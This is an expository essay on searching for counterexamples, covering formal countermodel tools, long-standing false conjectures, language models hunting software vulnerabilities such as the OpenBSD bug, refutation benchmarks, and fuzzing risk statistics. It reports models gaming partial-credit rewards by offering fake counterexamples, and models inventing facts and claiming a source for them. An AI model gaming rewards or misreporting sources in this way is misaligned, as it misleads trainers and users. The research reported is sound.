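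Suppose a program finishes searching the tables with up to four elements, finds no countermodel, and runs out of time while working on five. This proves that any countermodel has at least five elements, but leaves open whether one exists among the five-element tables that the program didn't reach. Readers can't tell how far the search got from "no countermodel found" alone, so a useful report also gives the largest size that the program finished.

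A search can sometimes cover every case of a given size without trying each one separately. Blanchette and Nipkow, in *Nitpick*, give the example of fitting 30 pigeons into 29 holes with at most one pigeon per hole. The solver their program uses shows in less than a second that none of the roughly 7 × 10⁴³ possible assignments works. It can rule out large groups of assignments together, for example those that differ only in which pigeon is which.

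Nitpick looks for countermodels to statements in the proof assistant Isabelle. Blanchette and Nipkow compared it with two other tools. Isabelle's Quickcheck tries random values, much like the Haskell library of the same name, and works only on statements that a computer can evaluate. Refute, like Nitpick, translates the search into a problem for a logic solver. The researchers took theorems from 20 areas, called theories in Isabelle, and altered 200 statements in each by swapping symbols or arguments, which made nearly all of them false. Each tool had 10 seconds per statement. These are the numbers of genuine counterexamples for five of the theories and for all 20 together:

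| Theory | Quickcheck | Refute | Nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 5 | 162 | 163 |
| Greatest common divisors | 119 | 1 | 124 |
| Lists | 78 | 3 | 117 |
| Maclaurin series | 43 | 0 | 26 |
| Ordinal numbers | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| All 20 theories | 664 | 989 | 2,166 |

Quickcheck could evaluate only 1,127 of the statements, and it refuted 59% of those. Nitpick did best overall, but its success rate ranged from 6% on ordinal numbers to over 80% on functions. So if Nitpick finds nothing, the user learns a lot about a statement on functions and almost nothing about one on ordinals. Blanchette and Nipkow say that more time would have made little difference. The altered statements are probably easier to refute than a mathematician's mistakes, because a random swap often produces something obviously false.

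In one case study, Nitpick found a flaw in a hotel's key card system within seconds, once the researchers had limited the search to one room and two guests. One guest checks in, then the other does, and then the first checks in again. If the first guest then opens the door with her first card by mistake, the other guest's card will open it too. Nitpick also found counterexamples to five statements that other provers had "proved", which exposed three bugs in those provers.

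### False, but with no finite countermodel

A function from a set to itself is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and surjective if every element of the set is an output. The claim that every such injective function is also surjective is true for finite sets. If a set has ten elements, an injective function gives ten different outputs, which use up the whole set. A program could check every function on sets up to any finite size and would never find a counterexample.

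The claim is false for infinite sets. On the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the function that adds one is injective, but it never gives 0. A search through finite cases fails here because none of them is a counterexample, whereas the search for x and y in Alice's division failed because the counterexample was large, even though it was in the space of cases.

Nitpick has to approximate infinite sets. It represents the natural numbers using only those from 0 to some limit and treats the rest as unknown, so it can show that a statement about all natural numbers is false, but generally not that one is true. If a countermodel would require such a statement to be true, Nitpick can use a cruder approximation, but then it labels any counterexample it finds "potential".

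A prover can sometimes do better by saturation. Assuming that the function f is injective but not surjective gives two clauses, "f(x) ≠ f(y), or x = y" and "f(x) ≠ c", where c is some element that f never reaches. A prover with suitable rules for equations can derive nothing new from these clauses, which shows, without constructing an infinite set, that they are consistent and the claim is false.

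The Equational Theories Project, a mathematical collaboration that began in 2024, is a large test of both searches. Its participants set out to determine which simple laws for an operation, such as x * y = y * x, imply which others. The project's *Infinite magma constructions* defines Austin pairs, which are pairs of laws where every finite structure that obeys the first also obeys the second, but some infinite structure obeys only the first.

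In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025), Vampire alternated between searching for proofs and searching for finite countermodels on about 22 million possible implications. It proved 8,173,585 and refuted 13,854,295, using finite countermodels for nearly all the refutations. According to the project's results, every implication that Vampire left unsolved is false, so anyone who concluded from the failed search for countermodels that they were true would have been wrong about all of them. Only 310 of these implications need an infinite countermodel. Vampire missed the others even though they have finite countermodels.

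### Two conjectures that held for a long time

Pólya's conjecture states that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. When n is 10, exactly half of the numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) have an odd number of prime factors. George Pólya raised the question in 1919 but didn't claim that the conjecture was true.

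Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958 by showing that a counterexample had to exist. He didn't find one, but estimated that it would be near 10³⁶¹. Two years later, Sherman Lehman found a counterexample with only nine digits, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found the smallest, 906,150,257. A search of every n up to 900 million would therefore have found no counterexample.

Mertens's conjecture also concerns prime factors. Give a number the value 0 if it is divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. Otherwise give it +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(x) is the sum of these values for all numbers up to x. For x = 10, the sum is

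1 − 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = −1.

Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that M(x) stays between −√x and √x for all x > 1. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) recounts that he relied on numerical evidence. The conjecture holds for every value that anyone has computed, now including all x up to 10¹⁶. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it is false.

They started by assuming that the conjecture is true. It then follows that M(x)/√x is very close to a sum of infinitely many waves,

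2 × Σ α cos(γy − ψ), where y = log x.

Each wave has a height α, frequency γ and shift ψ, which come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. If the conjecture holds, the sum must stay between −1 and 1. But the heights add up to infinity, so the sum can exceed 1 wherever enough of the large waves peak together.

Places where many waves are near their peaks together are extremely rare. Suppose fifty waves must each be within a tenth of a cycle of their peak. If their positions are independent, a random y meets this condition with probability 0.2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵. Odlyzko and te Riele instead turned the search into the problem of finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), for which a fast algorithm had recently become available. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) gives their result: M(x)/√x must rise above 1.06 for some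 x and fall below −1.009 for some other x.

No one knows a specific x at which the Mertens conjecture fails. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, proved that one exists below about exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with more than eight billion billion digits. The original disproof had led to a limit of exp(3.21 × 10⁶⁴). Their search took half a day on a single core, because a better lattice method made it millions of times faster. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) calls it futile at present to try to find the first counterexample exactly. Ruling out all x up to exp(10¹⁹) would establish far more about the zeros of the zeta function than mathematicians now know.

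The disproof is still a complete refutation. In one version of the final check, a reader adds up about 15,000 waves at a given y and confirms that the total is greater than 1. A theorem then guarantees a counterexample below a stated limit. The reader has to understand or trust that theorem, but doesn't have to see an x for which M(x) is too large.

### When many checked cases are good evidence

People often infer that a claim is probably true because it has held in very many cases. Sometimes checking a few cases is enough to prove the claim. One example is the claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The sum and n² are both quadratic polynomials in n, and two quadratic polynomials that agree at three points agree everywhere, so checking n = 1, 2 and 3 proves the claim for all n.

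Randomly checking items from a collection, as with Alice's list of published papers, can also give strong evidence that errors in the collection are rare, but hardly any evidence that there are none.

With Mertens's conjecture, the checked cases were the smallest ones, and they are unrepresentative. Experiments by Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune suggested that the extremes of M(x)/√x grow roughly like

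½ × √(log log log x).

This formula gives 0.52 for x = 10⁸, 0.57 for x = 10¹⁶ and 0.60 for x = 10³². The ratio rises only slightly each time the number of digits doubles, and it reaches 1, where the conjecture fails, only at about exp(5.15 × 10²³). Kim and Nguyen's lower limit casts doubt on the exact formula, but the first failure could still be far beyond what a computer can check directly.

How much a record of passed checks is worth depends on how likely the same record would be if the claim were false. For Mertens's conjecture up to 10¹⁶, it would be very likely, so the passed checks are weak evidence. However many cases pass, we also need some reason to think that failures would appear in the range that was easy to check, such as a theorem about the size of the smallest counterexample or experience with similar claims.

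Theory can also provide reason to doubt a conjecture when every checked case supports it. In 1942, Albert Ingham showed that Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures would both require exact arithmetical relations among the zeros of the zeta function, which mathematicians had no other reason to expect. This was stronger evidence against the conjectures than another million passed cases would have been for them.

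Suppose Alice defends Mertens's conjecture in a debate. She can offer as many passed cases as the judge wants, and Bob can't name a single x that fails. If the judge accepts only explicit counterexamples, Alice will always win, however good Bob is at mathematics. Bob can win only if the judge can check an argument that a counterexample exists, perhaps after Bob has broken it into steps as small as those about the viewer. Checking most of these steps would take much more mathematics than comparing M(x) with √x.

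## How well language models find counterexamples

A language model can use all the methods described so far, because it can write a fuzzer, list small cases or call a prover. It can also read a program or an argument to work out where the flaws might be. Debaters will be language models, so it matters how well they search. The clearest evidence comes from software and mathematics, where a crash detector or a proof checker can confirm whether a counterexample is real.

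### Searching by reading

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described using Claude Mythos Preview to look for unknown vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a paragraph of instructions that amounted to "find a security vulnerability". In a typical run, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a bug and runs the program to test it. It can add debugging code or use a debugger. It repeats these steps as often as it needs, then reports either that there is no bug or that it has found one, with an input that triggers it.

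The researchers told each agent to concentrate on a different file, because hundreds of identical runs would keep finding the same bugs. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet gets a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down the list. Another copy of the model then read each report and filtered out bugs that were real but unimportant.

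AFLFast also concentrates its effort where new results seem likely, but it relies on counts from earlier inputs, whereas the model predicts from reading the files. Engineers neglected the code in Exiv2 that writes files because it looked less exposed, and a model could make the same mistake. If the money runs out before the agents reach the low-rated files, nobody will have searched them.

Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer makes them easy to verify. Their results are therefore weak evidence about bugs like Shellshock, which crash detectors miss.

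### The OpenBSD bug

The oldest bug that Mythos Preview found was the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, which involved two defects. First, when another computer confirmed a range of bytes, OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, which was harmless on its own. The second defect was in a list of "holes", the ranges of bytes that OpenBSD has sent but the other computer hasn't confirmed.

Suppose OpenBSD has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the other computer has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list contains one hole, 11 to 14. When a new confirmation arrives, OpenBSD deletes any holes the confirmation covers. If the confirmation starts beyond everything confirmed so far, OpenBSD also adds a new hole to the end of the list. If one confirmation triggers both steps, OpenBSD tries to attach the new hole to the one it has just deleted, and the whole system crashes.

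The confirmation has to start at or before byte 11 and also after byte 20, which is possible because of how OpenBSD compares byte numbers. These numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero, so OpenBSD uses the sign of the difference between two numbers to decide which comes first. If the numbers ran only from 0 to 255, a would come before b when a − b, after wrapping around, is 128 or more. The number 140 would then come before 11, because 140 − 11 is 129, and after 20, because 20 − 140 wraps around to 136. With 32 bits, an attacker needs a start about 2³¹ away from the genuine byte numbers, which the missing check allows.

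In this example, only about ten of the 4.3 billion possible starts work. A fuzzer drawing starts at random could have found the bug in about 430 million tries on average, or half a day at 10,000 tries a second, but only with a harness that kept setting up connections with one hole. Coverage would have helped very little, because a start that misses by one takes the same branches as one that misses by a million. The model could instead work out from the code which starts would pass both comparisons.

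### What the search cost

Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000, and the runs produced this bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found the H.264 bug and several others.

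Suppose each run on OpenBSD had a one in a thousand chance of finding the crash. The probability that a thousand runs would all miss it is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,000 runs, which would cost up to $60,000 at the same price per run. The real chance could easily be several times higher or lower, because one success is too few to estimate it precisely. The chance also differs between runs, since an agent assigned to the file with the bug is much more likely to find the crash than the others.

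### Checks on the findings, and what earlier models missed

These are the developer's own figures, and outsiders could check few of them at first. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. For some, it published hashes, short fingerprints that let readers verify later that a document existed at the time and hasn't changed since. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89%.

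One report, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A*, since made public, describes a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for the Dirac video format. An 83-byte file makes the decoder write 18,432 bytes past the end of its memory. The model rated the bug "critical", and the security firm Calif confirmed it but rated it "high". FFmpeg's developers released a patch a week after receiving the report. The crash log comes from a libFuzzer harness for this decoder, so a fuzzer could have reached the bug if it had produced the right 83 bytes.

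Such checks can show that a finding is real, but not how many bugs the model missed. Counting those requires another searcher to examine the same code. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in programs from OSS-Fuzz, and grades the worst crash from 1 to 5. The earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest grades and took full control of ten fully patched programs (grade 5).

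So Opus 4.6 found no crash on at least 300 entry points where Mythos Preview later found one. Anyone who had taken those failed runs as evidence that the code was sound would have been wrong each time. Mythos Preview has presumably missed bugs too, but we can't see them in this comparison until a better searcher examines the same programs.

### Breaking wrong programs

Programming competitions provide another exact oracle. Suppose a program has to pick the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a 10 kg limit. It repeatedly takes the item with the highest value per kilogram among those that still fit. If there is one 6 kg item worth $66 and two 5 kg items worth $50 each, the program takes the 6 kg item and has no room for another. It ends with $66, but the two 5 kg items would have fit and are worth $100. These three items are a counterexample, and anyone with a correct program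 can verify it by running both programs on them.

In early 2025, Sinha and colleagues released REFUTE, a benchmark that asks models to find inputs on which incorrect programs from the competition site Codeforces fail. The best models could solve about 48% of the problems but found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, as Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) recount in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. Showing a model a correct solution wasn't enough to close the gap. Models rarely tried random inputs on their own. When the researchers told them to, most did worse overall, but they also found counterexamples to another 6% of the programs they had failed on before. These models are now long out of date, but the 6% suggests that reading code and searching randomly find partly different bugs.

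*CodeHacker* (2026) has a model look for inputs that break programs that passed a benchmark's tests but failed the stricter official tests. Every program therefore has a counterexample that an earlier search missed. The model writes only the input, and a verified program supplies the correct output, so the model can't succeed by making up a wrong expected output.

### Disproving mathematical statements

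CounterMath, an early benchmark in mathematics, lacked such an oracle. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs*. A model has to decide whether each of 1,216 statements from university textbooks on counterexamples is true. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best F1 score, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, with 60.1 out of 100. Of the examples it gave, 39.8% fully matched the textbook's reasoning. But another language model, GPT-4o, judged the matches, and it could reject a valid example because it differed from the one in the book.

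Lean, a proof assistant, removes this problem by accepting a counterexample only with a complete formal proof that it works. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find counterexamples and write these proofs. To get enough claims, they took theorems and removed one condition from each. For example, a² < b² holds whenever 0 ≤ a < b. Without the condition that a is at least 0, the claim is false, and a = −3 and b = 1 refute it. They produced about 575,000 claims this way, though some may still be true because the theorem didn't need the removed condition.

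A counterexample has to violate the removed condition, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. Li and colleagues used this to give partial credit. A model earned 0.2 points for proving that its example violated the removed condition and 0.8 for proving that it refuted the claim. The pair a = −1 and b = 5 would earn only the 0.2, because 1 is less than 25 and the claim still holds. The models solved about 49% of the validation problems on the first try with partial credit and 43% without it. Partial credit works somewhat like a fuzzer's coverage, because it rewards progress before the search succeeds.

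On 1,058 problems adapted from CounterMath, the trained models proved 222 counterexamples on the first try, compared with 127 for the best existing prover tested. With nine tries per problem, the trained models proved 302, only 36% more. Some of the problems may have no solution because a language model made mistakes when translating them into Lean. The trained models were small and the provers they were compared with date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

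Zouak and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. They also removed conditions from theorems, but they checked the models' examples with Python instead of Lean. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short program for each claim to test whether an example meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. Six commercial models from the Gemini and DeepSeek families found counterexamples to between 42% and 58% of 201 claims on the first try, and up to 77% with eight tries. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' results and agreed with 97.7% of them.

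### Training a model that objects to everything

Zouak and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on false claims. They then tested whether it could still recognise true theorems:

| Training | Counterexamples found on first try | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| Imitating correct counterexamples | 35% | 0% |
| Then reinforcement learning with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
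| Then reinforcement learning without partial credit | 50% | 65% |

After imitation training, the model offered a "counterexample" to every true theorem. It had learned what a counterexample looks like, but not that it has to break the conclusion. Reinforcement learning with the Python programs as the oracle fixed this, but it worked much less well when the model could get partial credit. Under partial credit, an example that met all the conditions without breaking the conclusion earned 0.35 points, while answering "none" lost 0.3. The model could therefore earn points without finding a refutation.

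The two kinds of reinforcement learning worked equally well on false claims, so a test on false claims alone would not have shown the difference between them. Similarly, if Bob trains only on arguments with flaws, he could learn to object every time, and trainers would notice only if his tests included sound arguments.

### Trying a statement and its negation

An open conjecture may be true or false, so Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. It trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. If the conjecture is that every n has some property, the negation is that some n lacks it. A prover can prove the negation by finding a specific n and showing that it lacks the property, or by showing indirectly that such an n exists, as Odlyzko and te Riele did for Mertens's conjecture.

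Li and colleagues note that some other provers try to disprove a statement only after failing to prove it. A prover that splits its time equally between proving and disproving needs at most twice as long as one that works only in the correct direction. But if both searches fail, the statement remains undecided.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A DeepMind team had used AI to translate the conjectures into Lean. A model succeeds if it proves either the conjecture or its negation. The best model settled 147 with at most $50 per attempt. On a random sample of 100, the best model settled 44 with $200 per attempt. Giving models access to 476,000 research papers didn't help, and neither did more elaborate agent procedures. Most of these conjectures have probably had little attention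 from mathematicians, so they may be much easier than Mertens's.

Some of the "disproofs" refuted a statement that nobody had conjectured. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), a mailing-list discussion that Adamczewski started, includes two examples. One conjecture concerned every positive whole number, but its Lean version also included zero, and the model used zero as the counterexample. In the other, the AI translation had mixed up two sequences. Lean correctly accepted both proofs because it checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement.

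Both "disproofs" cost about a dollar or less, and Adamczewski recommends scepticism whenever a model settles a conjecture for under $5. A mistake in the translation is often much easier to find than a flaw in the conjecture, so a searcher that accepts either will tend to find the mistake first. In a debate, Bob could similarly refute a slightly different version of Alice's claim, and a judge who checks only whether his argument is valid would wrongly declare him the winner.

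### Whether good solvers are good refuters

A model that can solve a problem has an advantage in refuting a wrong solution, because it can run its correct program and the wrong one on many inputs and look for outputs that differ. But if the wrong program fails on only one input in a trillion, the model still has to find that input. In REFUTE, finding counterexamples wasn't easy even when the models were given a correct solution.

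Other results also suggest that a model can be good at one of these skills and poor at the other. Zouak and colleagues tested five 7-billion-parameter models trained specifically for mathematics. The best found counterexamples to 30% of the claims, no more than Qwen3-4B did before training. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on problems such as calculating the stress in a beam, some of which rested on an impossible premise. Seven models each solved at least 22 of 25 problems in one part of the test, but together they missed a bad premise 43 times in another. In 25 of those cases they hadn't examined the premise at all. The test used only five underlying designs, so the results may not hold for engineering problems in general.

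Noticing a flaw doesn't always lead to a refutation either. In eight replies, an older or smaller model in the same study noted that something was wrong, but in five of them it still gave numbers for a state that couldn't exist, such as the bending moment left in a beam after a load that would have collapsed it.

An example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) suggests that a model may leave a premise unexamined because the premise lets it finish a calculation. A problem mentioned 14 items but no price. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model said it couldn't calculate a total in dollars. When the question instead added that Jones sold each item for $3, which nothing in the problem supported, the model answered $42 without comment. Reading the question's "given that" as permission to assume the price could excuse this answer, but on other questions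 models sometimes claimed that the invented fact came from the source text, which that reading wouldn't excuse. A debater with this habit would find gaps in Alice's argument but accept a false figure that fills one.

Some evidence also suggests that the skills support each other. Carlini and colleagues say they didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In *Learning to Disprove*, DeepSeek's specialised prover found 127 counterexamples on the first try, while the company's general reasoning model found 61. Part of that gap comes from the prover's practice at writing Lean. Training to refute can also help with solving. After training on 1,025 proofs that use examples, a model in the CounterMath study improved from 80.5% to 87.9% on MATH, a standard test of competition problems.

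The two skills probably improve together as models get better, but too loosely for a test of one to measure the other. Trainers who want to know whether Bob can refute wrong answers should therefore test him on wrong answers, including wrong answers to questions he can answer correctly.

### When a judge replaces the exact oracle

A model's main advantage over random search is that it can change which attempts are likely. A fuzzer has almost no chance of generating an input with 65,536 slices in one frame, but a model that has read the code can construct one deliberately. It can also combine conditions from different parts of a program, as with the two comparisons in OpenBSD. Symbolic execution does this more rigorously, but a model can also use comments, documentation and its knowledge of similar bugs. But a model tries far fewer inputs than a fuzzer, and it may never test assumptions it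 makes by default.

All the successes with software and Lean relied on an oracle that rejects nearly every false refutation. A model with such an oracle can be wrong most of the time and still succeed, since a bad hypothesis wastes only the time it takes to test. Suppose Bob writes 100 objections to an argument and only one is valid. An exact oracle accepts that one and rejects the other 99. A human or AI judge might accept 90% of valid objections and 5% of invalid ones. On average, that judge accepts 0.9 valid objections and about five invalid ones, so about 85% of the accepted objections are wrong. If training rewards Bob for each accepted objection, most of his reward comes from invalid ones.

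Bob also lacks the feedback that Mythos Preview gets during a run. When Mythos Preview suspects that a number will overflow, it can run the program, see that nothing happens and revise its hypothesis. If Bob suspects that a research plan will fail because two of its assumptions conflict, he usually can't run the plan to find out. He can ask the judge, but he learns only whether his objection convinced the judge. Bob may still be able to check some parts of the plan exactly, with a calculation or a short program, and the results on finding software bugs are much more relevant to those parts.

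## Estimating the risk that remains after a search finds nothing

The record of a failed search gives some information about what the next try might find. If a fuzzer's last million inputs all behaved like earlier ones, the next input probably will too. If one in a hundred inputs still triggers new behavior, the behavior the fuzzer hasn't seen yet may include crashes. Statistical methods can estimate the risk from this record. But the estimate depends on the fuzzer as well as the program, so it can be tiny even when the program has a serious bug.

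### Inputs as insects

Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rainforest, so they sort the ones they catch by species and estimate from this sample how much they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same idea to fuzzing. Each input corresponds to a caught insect, and the engineer decides what counts as a species, for example the path an input takes through the program together with whether it crashes.

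The forest corresponds to the inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. Böhme notes that his statistics apply only to those inputs. A fuzzer limited to 1 MB files provides no information about bugs that need a 2 GB file, just as traps on the forest floor provide none about insects that never leave the treetops.

### What the next try might find

Suppose a fuzzer has made n tries without finding a bug. Three quantities describe its next try:

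- **Residual risk (r)** is the probability that the next try exposes a bug.
- **Discovery probability (m)** is the probability that the next try shows anything new, whether new code or a bug.
- **Coverage rate (U)** is the average number of new things that the next try shows.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, use the fact that r ≤ m ≤ U. r can't exceed m because every try that exposes an undiscovered bug counts as discovering something new. m can't exceed U because a try that shows fifty new things adds fifty times as much to U as a try that shows one, but the same amount to m.

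For example, suppose 1% of inputs reach an untested 50-line function, and 1% of those inputs crash at its last line. Then r is 0.0001, m is 0.01 and U is about 0.5.

To guarantee that r ≤ m, the engineer has to count a crash as new even when it happens in code that has already run. The web server's faulty division had already run 1,910 times, so an input that made it fail wouldn't have reached a new line of code. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* does this by splitting each path into two species, one for inputs that crash and one for inputs that don't.

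Measuring r directly would require knowing which inputs trigger the undiscovered bugs. A fuzzer reaches new code much more often than it finds bugs, so engineers estimate m or U and use the estimate as an upper limit on r.

### Counting what turned up once

The Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability is

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of species that have turned up exactly once in n tries. Suppose ten inputs take the paths A, A, B, A, C, A, B, A, D, A. Only C and D occur once, so the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 2/10, or 20%.

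The estimate assumes that the fuzzer chooses every input independently and in the same way, so each of the ten inputs was equally likely to come last. The last input is a discovery only if its path occurs nowhere else in the list, which is true of two of the ten inputs.

This reasoning gives the chance that the tenth input was new, but we want the chance that the eleventh will be, which is slightly lower. After n inputs, a path i with probability pᵢ adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate on average, but pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ to the true chance of a discovery. For a path with a probability of one in a thousand, these two terms differ by 0.1%.

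Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The Germans picked three-letter groups from a book for their keys, and Turing wanted to know how likely it was that he had already seen the next group. The Fuzzing Book simulates a simple version of this. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next group would be new was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that hadn't appeared in the first 2,000.

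Böhme tried the estimate on a week-long AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, a library for JPEG images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

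An engineer who looked only at the time since the last new path would have thought AFL was closer to finishing after 12 hours than after 24. That time fluctuates much more than the Good–Turing estimate because it depends on a single discovery, while the estimate uses every path seen exactly once.

The same counts can be used to estimate how many paths AFL would eventually find. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number found so far, where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths and the formula gave a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, it gave about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour estimate was too low.

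### One input, a thousand new lines

Paths are convenient to count because each input takes exactly one. If an engineer counts blocks of code instead, a single input can reach a thousand new blocks, so f₁/n estimates the coverage rate U, which can be much larger than the discovery probability m.

Lee and Böhme illustrate the problem with an imaginary program. Most inputs run 20 to 30 blocks of code, but a few go down a rarely used branch and run about a thousand. Try 100 is the first to take that branch, and try 190 is the second:

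| Tries | Blocks seen once | Good–Turing estimate | Tries containing such a block | Lee and Böhme's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 189 | 1,019 | 5.39 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

At try 100, the number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21. An engineer can't use 10.21 as a probability because it is greater than 1.

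Lee and Böhme instead count the tries that contain at least one block that appears in no other try, and divide that number by n. The thousand new blocks all came from one try, so they raise the count by one and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03. The argument about which try came last works here too, because the last try is a discovery exactly when it contains a block that no other try contains. Ma and Chao had already developed this estimator. Lee and Böhme found a way to apply it to fuzzing without storing the coverage of every input, which would take far too much memory.

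They tested the new estimate on eight programs using AFL++ with coverage guidance switched off, so that the fuzzer chose its inputs in the same way throughout. To measure the true discovery probability at any point, they had the fuzzer generate as many inputs again as it already had and counted how many showed something new. Across the eight programs, the new estimate's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. The improvement was greatest on SQLite, a database, where the error was 2% of Good–Turing's, and smallest on libpng, an image library, where it was 95%.

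In one 24-hour run on FreeType, the font library, the fuzzer reached 425 blocks of code exactly once, but only 59 inputs accounted for all of them. When it then generated as many inputs again as it had in those 24 hours, 58 of the new inputs reached new code. In a run on libpng, the fuzzer reached six blocks exactly once, each with a different input, so counting blocks and counting inputs gave the same estimate, which was twice the true value.

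An engineer might decide to stop once the discovery probability falls below a chosen limit. Lee and Böhme compared when each method would tell the engineer to stop with when the limit was really reached:

| Program and limit | Limit reached after | Good–Turing | Lee and Böhme |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType, 1 in 10,000 | 93 minutes | 355 minutes | 92 minutes |
| SQLite, 1 in 10,000 | 329 minutes | Not within 24 hours | 348 minutes |
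| libpng, 1 in 10 million | 292 minutes | 565 minutes | 539 minutes |
| libpcap, 1 in 100 million | 2 minutes | 781 minutes | 567 minutes |

Overall, the new method wasted about a seventh as much testing time. Both methods did badly on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, because the unguided fuzzer rarely found anything new there and the estimates were based on very little data.

These comparisons concern new code, but Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with residual risk itself, using four programs with bugs that an unguided fuzzer can find within a day. On average, Good–Turing's estimates were between about 125 and 3,600 times the true risk, and the new estimates were between about 40 and 350 times. Lee and Böhme describe this as an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude, but their averages for each program improve by factors of 3 to 20. Reaching new code usually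 doesn't expose a bug, so even a perfect estimate of the discovery probability would be far above the risk.

For an unguided fuzzer, a run without crashes gives a simpler limit on the residual risk, without using coverage. If the risk were 3/n, the chance of n tries without a crash would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. After a million tries without a crash, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below three in a million. This limit is lower than the coverage-based estimate whenever more than three tries contain something seen only once. But it also assumes that the fuzzer has chosen its inputs in the same way throughout the run, which the most popular fuzzers don't do.

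### A fuzzer that learns

When an input reaches new code, AFL adds that input to its queue and starts mutating it. AFL's chance of finding a particular bug can therefore rise during the run, so an estimate based on all its past tries will be wrong. This error is called adaptive bias.

The "bad!" program shows how large the error can be. The fuzzer starts from "good", changes one byte at a time and always mutates its newest seed. On average, it finds "badd" after 3,072 tries. Only the path taken by "badd" has then occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 1/3,072. But the next try has a 1/1,024 chance of producing "bad!" and crashing the program. A few tries later, another input will have taken the same path as "badd". The estimate then falls to zero because no path has occurred exactly once, but the chance of a crash is still 1/1,024.

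The order of the tries matters here because "badd" could appear only after "baod", so the tries were no longer all equally likely to have come last. In a larger program, the fuzzer might spend ten million tries on other code before it finds "badd". The estimate from this one path would then be one in ten million, nearly 10,000 times too low.

In 2018, Böhme's preliminary tests with AFL on six programs had suggested that the estimates worked reasonably well despite adaptive bias. But in the libjpeg-turbo run, a statistical forecast was much too low. AFL had covered 70.5% of the statements after 10 minutes, and the forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but AFL reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive search.

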